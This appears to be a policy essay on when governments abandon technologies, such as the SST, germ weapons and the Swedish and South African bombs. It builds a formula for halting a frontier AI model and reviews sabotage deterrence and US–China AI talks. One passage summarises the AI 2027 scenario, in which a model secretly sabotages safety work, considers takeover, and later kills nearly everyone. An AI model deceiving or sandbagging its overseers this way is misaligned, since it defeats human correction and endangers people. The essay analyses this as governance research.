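British ministers knew the commercial case for Concorde was weak, but they were held to the project by an agreement with France, which wanted the plane more than they did. A government that builds AI data centres jointly with an ally could find it just as hard to withdraw, even if its own officials had lost faith in the project.

### Germ weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union

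The US Army had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. By the late 1960s it had stockpiled anthrax, botulinum toxin and five other agents at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* adds that the Army had two fungi for destroying crops, and that the living agents had a limited shelf life.

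In 1969 the Nixon administration spent six months reviewing the US biological weapons programme, with every relevant agency taking part, and concluded that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. The Pentagon had long insisted that it needed them to match the Soviet Union, according to Time's *Banning the Germs*. Nixon overruled the Pentagon on 25 November and announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy its stocks. He warned of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A few months later he extended the decision to toxins.

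Nixon publicly cited the danger of germ weapons when he renounced them, but giving them up also suited the United States militarily. The country could easily do without them because it had nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against America, "we'll nuke 'em." American officials also worried that smaller countries would copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which would erode the advantage of a country that could afford expensive ones.

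The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but then expanded its weapons programme. The convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

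Soviet leaders may have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a secret programme to make it waste money. Soviet biologists also had their own reasons to support the weapons work, which paid for modern laboratories. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how Nixon's officials reached their decision and some of its unintended consequences.

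The United States gave up biological weapons for good while its main rival, the Soviet Union, secretly built far more of them. When defectors revealed the size of the Soviet programme, Washington pressed Moscow for access to its laboratories and did not rebuild its own arsenal. This restraint was impressive, but American officials did not believe they had lost anything they needed.

### Safeguard and the Superconducting Super Collider

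Safeguard was an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Nixon announced it in March 1969. In August the Senate tied 50–50 on a motion to block it, and the vice-president broke the tie. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and their explosions could have blinded the radars that guided them. A 1972 treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, and they cut this to one in 1974.

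The United States spent about $6 billion on missile defense and finished only one site, in North Dakota, which could have no more than 100 interceptors. In October 1975, within days of the site becoming fully operational, the House voted to close it, and the Army shut it down early the next year. The Soviet Union kept the interceptors that protected Moscow. Congress could accept this imbalance because 100 interceptors would not stop thousands of Soviet warheads, and the United States relied on its ability to retaliate.

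The Superconducting Super Collider was a purely scientific project that would have collided protons in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion, but by 1993 the estimate had passed $11 billion. President Clinton warned Congress that abandoning the project would compromise American leadership in basic science. Congress cancelled it that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

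In this case a rival did gain. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved its own large collider the following year and used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. American physicists joined the European project, and the United States helped pay for it. Congress gave up the lead in a field where the country in second place still shared in the results, so the United States lost much less than a country that comes second in a war.

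### Sweden's bomb

Neutral Sweden began studying nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a plan for the civilian power programme to supply material for weapons as well. A state company would build reactors that ran on Sweden's own uranium and produced plutonium, while a defence agency designed the bombs. By 1955 the agency thought a weapon was technically feasible if it had the plutonium, and it wanted 100 small ones for the battlefield.

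Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured the bomb. His Social Democratic Party was divided, and Inga Thorsson, who led its women's federation, opposed nuclear weapons so strongly that in 1956 she and a female cabinet minister walked out of a board meeting. Erlander postponed the decision, arguing that Sweden did not yet know enough and that choosing the bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1958 parliament funded only research on protecting the country against nuclear attack, but this research also served as cover for studying weapons design.

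Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, calls this kind of policy *nuclear hedging*, a middle course between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. It let supporters prepare, but it also gave opponents years to campaign. In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported the bomb and 36% opposed it. By 1965, only 17% supported it and 69% opposed it. The armed forces lost their enthusiasm too. The army and navy expected the air force to take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, adds that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal together. Its leaders also reasoned that the bomb would make Sweden a more likely target.

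American policy reinforced these doubts. The United States sold Sweden missiles that its forces came to depend on, and it lowered the price of enriched uranium, so a reactor less suitable for making bombs became the cheaper choice. Swedish commanders also came to believe that America would protect them, which made it easier to give up the bomb whether or not America had promised to do so. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington told them this, but the Polish research centre OSW states that Sweden secretly received American assurances in the 1960s.

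When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968, it was within a few years of being able to produce a nuclear weapon, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010). Its decision to give up nuclear weapons has held, although Cole, who dates the decision to 1972, regards it as more a moratorium than a permanent ban. In October 2025 the country's supreme commander denied rumours of a new programme, saying there was no plan to restart it "right now", according to *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program* (Allen, 2025).

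### South Africa's bomb

South Africa went further than Sweden and built six nuclear weapons, which it scrapped in 1990 and 1991. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, notes that no other country has dismantled an arsenal it had made itself. The white minority government got its first weapon in late 1979, while it was fighting an increasingly bloody war in Angola against Soviet-armed Angolan and Cuban troops. It never tested one publicly or announced that it had any, according to *Apartheid and Aggression*. If it faced defeat, it planned to tell Western governments about the bombs to frighten them into helping.

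By the time F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989, the security threat to the country had faded. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and its nuclear weapons were an obstacle to better relations with the West. De Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. He told parliament about the programme only in March 1993, and put its cost at about 750 million rand, less than $300 million at the time.

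Horton's study for the US Air Force emphasises the South African leaders' view of regional security and their wish for international recognition. Some critics suspect that the white government also disarmed to keep nuclear weapons from a domestic rival, the African National Congress, with which de Klerk was about to negotiate. Either way, his government had much less use for the weapons by then.

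### What the cases have in common

The table compares the six technologies that sponsors gave up with the two that they did not.

| Technology | Main reason for the outcome | Did officials expect a rival to gain? | Substitute | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American SST, cancelled 1971 | Public opposition and doubtful economics | Supporters did, most senior officials did not | Ordinary jets | Yes |
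| American germ weapons, renounced 1969 | Little military use, with danger as a further reason | The Pentagon did, Nixon did not | Nuclear weapons | Hardly |
| Safeguard, closed 1976 | Little use for the cost | Not much | The threat of retaliation | Yes, by satellite |
| Super Collider, cancelled 1993 | Cost | Yes, in scientific standing | Smaller machines, and work at CERN | Yes |
| Swedish bomb, given up 1968 | Opposition and cost, with American pressure | No, the Soviet Union already had the bomb | Conventional forces and supposed American protection | Yes, by inspection |
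| South African bomb, scrapped 1990–91 | Little use once the threat had faded | No | Better relations with the West | Yes, by inspection |
| Soviet germ weapons, expanded after 1972 | Distrust, secrecy and support from scientists | Probably, from a suspected American programme | Nuclear weapons | No |
| Concorde, finished | French prestige and a treaty without an exit | Yes, the United States | Ordinary jets | Yes |

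Sponsors mostly stopped once they thought the technology was worth little to them and something else would do the job. Every sponsor in the table that gave up a technology had a substitute, but having one does not guarantee that a sponsor will stop. The Soviet Union continued its program despite having nuclear weapons, and Britain continued its own despite having ordinary jets.

States seldom gave up a technology because of its danger alone. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons comes closest, but his own review had found that they had little military use. The ability to verify what a rival was doing mattered less to the original decision than to whether the rival also stopped. The United States renounced germ weapons before there was a treaty to enforce, and Congress closed the Safeguard missile defense system without asking the Soviet Union to close its own. The Soviet Union, however, kept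 developing germ weapons in secret laboratories after it signed the treaty banning them.

It also mattered who made the decision. Nixon wanted the SST and Clinton wanted the Super Collider, but Congress stopped both by refusing to pay. The Pentagon wanted to keep its germ weapons, but Nixon overruled it. The agency that ran a project never led the campaign to end it, which supports the case for giving someone other than the promoter the power to stop a project. Frontier AI is harder to stop because private companies pay for most frontier models, so a government can't halt them by cutting its own funding. It has to order a halt, then defend the order in court and to investors.

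### Did anyone give up a decisive technology?

None of these sponsors gave up a technology it expected to be decisive against a rival. Sweden's 100 battlefield weapons might have increased an invader's losses, but they would not have defeated the Soviet Union. South Africa's bombs might have saved the government in an emergency, and it scrapped them when it no longer feared one.

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it offered to give the weapon up. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, and the United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb, wanted the American ones destroyed first. The plan failed, and the United States kept its bombs.

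*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what AI researchers have learned from this period. Some value it as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly. Others take it as a warning that rivals are unlikely to think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Even when the Americans were willing to consider giving up the bomb, they first wanted proof that nobody else could build one. Without verification, a government sponsoring AI would need to trust its rival's promises about software as well as factories.

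An older example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years after guns had helped decide the country's civil wars. This looks more like denying a weapon to rivals than giving one up, because the shoguns had already won and the restrictions kept guns from their domestic enemies. No foreign power threatened Japan for most of the period.

### What the record leaves out

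A technology that a government has abandoned nearly always looks less valuable in hindsight. American Heritage judges that the failure of the SST saved the United States from a commercial disaster, and Concorde's poor sales make that easy to believe. If Concorde had sold 200 aircraft, the 1971 vote to stop the SST would now look like a remarkable sacrifice, or a blunder. How much a sponsor was willing to sacrifice depends on what it believed when it stopped. McNamara had expected the American plane to succeed, but by 1971 much of the confidence in it had gone.

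Quietly dropped projects leave few traces, and secret ones may leave none. South Africa destroyed much of its technical paperwork along with its bombs, and the world learned the details because de Klerk chose to announce them. Levite warns that scholars of nuclear proliferation pay too little attention to restraint and to the biases in their data. A count of abandoned technologies can also include some that were never abandoned. Anybody counting cases in 1975 would have listed Soviet germ weapons as given up by treaty, because the programme's growth was secret.

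Eight famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often governments hold back, but a better one for studying the circumstances in which they do.

### Why some researchers expect more restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, thinks people are too pessimistic about whether states can give up technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he lists many that states abandoned, even though people at the time often thought they were inevitable. They include a Soviet forerunner of the internet, weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas also has a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigating.

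Maas's most important disagreement with the pattern in the table is about motive. He thinks states sometimes give up viable weapons because of their risks or moral objections, though people often assume afterwards that the weapons were never viable and that the states would otherwise have raced for them. Nixon's germ weapons are a good test of this. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that such weapons could work across large areas, and the Soviet Union thought them worth a huge effort. A different president might therefore not have judged them to be of "little military use". The table records the reasons officials gave, so it cannot show how far they adjusted their view of a weapon's usefulness to fit a decision they wanted to make for other reasons.

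Other cases on Maas's list fit the table better than they fit his argument. The United States spent about $1 billion over 15 years on a nuclear-powered aircraft, and in 1958 an American magazine wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one. Kennedy cancelled the project in March 1961, by which time long-range missiles could do the job. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further. In a version for the Effective Altruism Forum, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, he writes that he does not yet believe restraint is warranted for AI.

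AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, looks for a narrower kind of case. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* wants situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Most of the cases in the table would not qualify, since the sponsors had selfish reasons to stop. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the group describes three that might:

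- Cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked most of the research.
- Several countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it so heavily that few companies build it, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards seldom permit such trials, and nobody ran one until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

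These cases suggest that strong social norms, backed by regulators, can hold back a technology even when nobody has concluded that it is useless. The group also says regulators can be so firm because they get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well. A minister who can count permits and jobs has the opposite incentive. The regulators' incentive to be cautious works because an ethics board has nothing to promote.

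Like most of Grace's examples, though, these cases do not show how a sponsor would act in a race. Italy could give up nuclear reactors and buy electricity elsewhere, and no rival government could have defeated it with cheaper power. AI Impacts gives a related weakness as its main reason for doubt, that nobody could easily have pocketed most of the value. A vaccine maker would not have earned much more by saving lives a month sooner, whereas AI developers and their governments expect to keep much of what a better model earns them.

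AI Impacts also doubts how well the lessons transfer to AI. A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. A country can tolerate a few violations of its nuclear rules because two reactors carry roughly twice the risk of one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, controls as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

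Maas lists three features that made restraint easier in the past: a long and uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thought all three were weak or missing in AI. The first two still are, since developers sell each model while building the next and several companies compete at the frontier. American polls on guardrails and data centres suggest that public aversion has grown since he wrote. Public opposition wore down the sponsoring governments in Sweden and in the dispute over the SST.

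That took about a decade in both countries. Erlander could safely postpone his decision because Sweden could not acquire a bomb without deciding to build one. Delay may be less safe with AI. The trends that *The Closing Window* describes, such as the spread of chips, continue while officials wait, and nobody knows how far they can go before governments lose the ability to stop.

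## Whether a sponsoring government would stop a model that beats its rivals

Erlander could postpone his decision about the Swedish bomb because he lost little by waiting. The decision is harder for a government whose developers have the world's best model and whose experts cannot say whether it is safe, because a rival may overtake them while the government waits. Whether the government should halt the model depends on how dangerous the model looks and what the rival would do.

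### The threshold for halting

Suppose the government must either deploy the model or halt it, and that five quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe.
- *A* is what the state gains by deploying the model if no catastrophe follows.
- *B* is what the state loses if a rival deploys its own model instead.
- *C* is what a catastrophe costs the state, whoever causes it.
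- *r* is the chance that the rival deploys an equally risky model anyway if the state halts.

A state that deploys gains *A* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *C* with probability *p*, so deploying is worth (1 − *p*)*A* − *pC* on average. A state that halts loses nothing if the rival holds back too. If the rival goes ahead, the state loses *C* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise, so halting is worth −*r*(*pC* + (1 − *p*)*B*). Halting is better when

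−*r*(*pC* + (1 − *p*)*B*) > (1 − *p*)*A* − *pC*.

Collecting the terms in *C* on the left gives

(1 − *r*)*pC* > (1 − *p*)(*A* + *rB*),

and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C* gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) > (*A* + *rB*) / ((1 − *r*)*C*).

The left side is the odds of a catastrophe. On the right, *C* is multiplied by 1 − *r* because halting prevents the catastrophe only if the rival also holds back.

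Let *A* and *B* both be 1 and *C* be 20, so that a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as losing to the rival. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what either side would gain or lose. The table gives the value of *p* above which halting is the better choice, with two variations.

| Chance that the rival goes ahead (*r*) | *A* = *B* = 1, *C* = 20 | Officials feel a quarter of the catastrophe (*C* = 5) | Losing to the rival is as bad as a catastrophe (*B* = 20) |
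|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 38% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 79% | 90% |

The threshold rises steeply with *r*, and if the rival is certain to go ahead, halting is never worthwhile, however dangerous the model is. The government should halt at a 5% risk of catastrophe if the rival is certain to hold back, even if it considers defeat as bad as catastrophe. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues used in their race model, and with the numbers in the first column, halting is worthwhile if *r* is below about 0.56.

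The formula counts only one model's danger if the state deploys, which favours going ahead. That is right if deploying first keeps the rival's model off the market, or if both models would fail for the same reason, as two models trained by the same method might. But if the rival would deploy in either case and its model could fail independently, halting removes one of two dangers, and the threshold at *r* = 0.9 falls from 49% to about 9%. The argument that the rival will deploy anyway is therefore a much weaker reason to deploy a dangerous model if the rival would do so even after the state had deployed its own.

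### Uncertain risks, short careers and long leads

Nobody knows *p* for a frontier model. Both sides of the comparison are linear in *p*, so an official who is unsure should use the probability-weighted average. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is only 1% and a 20% chance that it is 40%. The average is 8.8%, which is enough to halt when the rival will hold back but not when *r* is 0.5. If she used the most likely figure, 1%, she would go ahead in both cases. In practice, the decision also depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that *p* is below the threshold, the government will halt an unverified model, but if evaluators must show that *p* is above it, the government will let the model go ahead.

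Officials may also bear little of *C*. They may have left office before a catastrophe happens, and much of the harm may fall on foreigners. The table's middle column shows how much this matters, but it applies only to disasters that officials expect to survive. Officials who expect only blame for accidents, as ethics boards do, will instead halt too early.

The formula does not include sunk costs, but a halt can cause new losses, such as a loan guarantee that falls due or embarrassment for a minister. If these losses equal the whole gain from deploying, which is 1, the threshold at *r* = 0 doubles to about 10%.

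A long lead, by contrast, gives a government more reason to intervene, because it can delay a model instead of giving it up. Suppose a three-month delay gives up a tenth of *A* and lets engineers remove half the risk. If the rival is more than three months behind, the delay is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1%. On these numbers, a government with a safe lead should delay almost any model that worries it. The American interventions of June 2026 were delays of this kind, with little given up. Leads are short, though, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed within weeks of Fable 5's release.

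### Igniting the atmosphere

The people who built the atomic bomb considered a small chance that it would end the world. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a reaction among nitrogen nuclei in the air, which might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders.

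Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck about his answer, and she published it in 1959. As Nautilus retells it, he decided that the project should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

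In the formula, with *r* at 0 and *A* at 1, a limit of three in a million means that the catastrophe is about 333,000 times as bad as going without the bomb. That ratio seems reasonable for the end of humanity. At Compton's limit, the expected toll in a world of 2.3 billion people was about 7,000 deaths. His remark about the Nazis implies that he would have stopped even if Germany had carried on. But a German bomb would have posed the same risk to the atmosphere, so stopping would have removed that risk only if Germany also failed or held back.

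The physicist Hans Bethe soon calculated that the air could not ignite, because hot air radiates energy away faster than the nitrogen reactions can supply it. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument. They deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and the air still lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than the bombs then planned could reach. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

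Bethe always said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not just improbable, and the physics supports him. But it is hard to see how anyone could have known at the time that the risk was below three in a million, because a complicated calculation is far more likely than that to contain a mistake. In March 1954, for example, designers from Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had treated as inert reacted, and fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

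At the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the state or the whole world. The flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior adviser, had expected, and he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Compton's limit is the clearest case of a sponsor's own leader naming a risk at which he would stop. He set it during a war against a rival he feared, but he never had to act on it. The physicists could work out a worst case from known laws, which AI evaluators cannot do. Everyone who judged the danger worked for the project that would have had to stop.

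### After Germany was out of the race

Fear of a German atomic bomb had started the American project. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission seized papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason.

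Everyone else on the Manhattan Project carried on, and the work sped up. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the project's last three years as in the three before. At its peak the project employed one in every thousand Americans. Its managers developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time and finished the first of each within three days of the other. Ord attributes this partly to a strict timetable, since the bombs had to be ready before the war ended. By 1945 the managers feared missing that deadline, whereas at first they had feared that an enemy would build a bomb before them.

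The *B* and *r* that had justified the project had fallen almost to zero, but *A* had grown. The bomb might end the war with Japan without an invasion, and it would strengthen the United States against the Soviet Union. Officials had also spent about $2 billion that they would have to explain to Congress. A government can therefore start building a technology because of a rival and continue for other reasons once the rival drops out. The case is weaker evidence about whether officials would accept a known risk of accident, because by 1945 the physicists thought the risk of ignition was negligible. With a negligible *p*, going ahead is the better choice under the formula whatever the rival does.

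### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended the meeting that October advised against it. Six thought the country should never build the weapon, because its destructive power had no limit and using it would kill vast numbers of civilians. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

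The committee in effect disputed the values of two quantities in the formula. Its members thought *B* was small, since the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic ones. Fermi and Rabi also thought a pledge could lower *r*. Anyone developing the bomb would have to test it, and other countries could detect a test from a distance, so the pledge would not need inspectors.

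The commission agreed with the scientists by three votes to two. President Truman then asked a committee of three senior officials for advice and met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to people who were there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, he replied that the United States therefore had no choice. He announced the decision the same day.

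Truman asked whether the Soviet Union *could* build the hydrogen bomb and took the answer as proof that it *would*. He therefore treated *r* as 1, and at that value no danger is great enough to justify stopping. He was probably right about the Soviet Union. Its physicists had been working on a design since 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity.

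But the committee may have been right about *B*. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in 1976 that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1953 was much weaker than the one the United States tested in 1952. On York's account, the American lead was long enough that Truman would have lost little by delaying, but he did not delay.

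*Notes on Dark Sun*, an essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the episode with AI today. In both, America was rapidly scaling up a powerful technology in competition with a communist rival, secrets were leaking, and a shortage of computing slowed the work. The dangers differ, though, because Truman's advisers feared what people would do with a hydrogen bomb, and nobody feared that one would act on its own. Truman's decision to pursue the bomb is good evidence that a president will overrule expert advisers when he is sure that a rival will go ahead, but poorer evidence of how a president would treat a weapon that might escape his control. None of the technologies that sponsors did give up had put a president in that position either.

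### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, imagines American officials facing that choice. In October 2027 of the scenario, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is using a model called Agent-4 to do its research when staff find signs that the model is misaligned. Tools for reading its internal activity show that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Its work on some safety problems also improves when engineers add random noise to its calculations, which suggests that it may have been spoiling the work on purpose. This evidence is not proof, and a Chinese developer is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

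The story then has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and engineers apply quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own aims, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The government meanwhile gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which preserves the lead while the safety work goes on. Humanity survives, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. AI 2027 states that this second course is not a recommendation.

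The story's two outcomes are invented, so they cannot show how a real committee would vote or what would happen next. Its description of the evidence is more useful. Officials would probably see ambiguous technical results, and someone would offer them an easy fix. If the fix removed the warning signs but not the fault, their estimate of *p* would fall while the real danger stayed the same. The slower ending also depends on the government lengthening the lead before using any of it for safety, which changes the calculation. A government would need the legal power to do that, and several more months in which the rival did not catch up.

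### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, predicts that the pressure to stop will come from rival states. A state that seemed about to build an AI capable of dominating the others would invite sabotage. Its rivals might spy first, then use covert cyberattacks to corrupt a training run. If those failed, they might attack power plants or bomb data centres. Because each state would know that the others could do this, none would try to build such an AI. The paper calls this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers.

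In the formula, a credible threat of sabotage lowers *r*. Suppose a government halts its own model but has a 50% chance of wrecking its rival's. If *r* was 0.9, it falls to 0.45, and the threshold for halting falls from 49% to about 12%. A state that expects its rival to wreck its project also has less reason to go ahead. If the threat works, a government can halt its own model without having to trust its rival or anyone else.

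The main difficulty with threatening sabotage is timing. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after a visible attack, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI exists. A government must therefore judge from outside how close a rival is, and it may strike too early or too late. The threat also gives each side a reason to hide its work and scatter it across many sites, which makes that judgment harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to discuss in advance how they would escalate, to build large data centres away from cities and to find ways of inspecting each other's work. Katzke and Futerman count the same attacks among the dangers of racing.

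Sabotage would also do little to stop a model that is merely useful, since no government is likely to bomb a data centre over one, even if the model had a serious chance of escaping control. And a state that stopped because it feared its rival's sabotage might start again as soon as it had better defences.

Wang now runs AI at Meta. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in an essay of 22 November 2026 he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. A threat between governments does not protect against a system that neither of them controls.

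### What the US–China dialogue has done to *r*

An agreement could lower *r* without threats, as Fermi and Rabi hoped in 1949. Katzke and Futerman, among others, think this is possible for AI because they believe each side would rather hold back if the other did. The formula shows how far an agreement would have to lower *r*. With *A* = *B* = 1 and *C* = 20, a government whose model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should halt it only if *r* is below about 0.38. If the chance is 20%, *r* can be as high as 0.67.

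Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described a September meeting between American and Chinese officials as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit between Trump and President Xi that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

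On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. However, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips rented in data centres abroad, and China objected.

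Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". This was a real change from September, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. At the same press conference he repeated his September slogan, now as "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

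The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said competition would continue, and called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA found that no written statement contains the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions human control but no limits on military systems, and nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The new understanding extends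 one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

None of this commits either government to hold back a model, so it has probably not lowered *r* much. The incident channel could help officials estimate *p*, since a warning about one country's model may reveal a fault in the other's. Shared tests would make it easier to agree on which models are too risky. Both would be useful first steps towards a limit. But a government deciding today whether to halt its best model could not rely on the dialogue to stop its rival's, and Bessent's remarks suggest he expects Chinese developers to go ahead.

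An agreement between Washington and Beijing might be enough for now, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese and each government can halt its own. Adding countries would make *r* harder to keep low. If three rivals each had an independent 0.3 probability of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.66. The American and Chinese presidents are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
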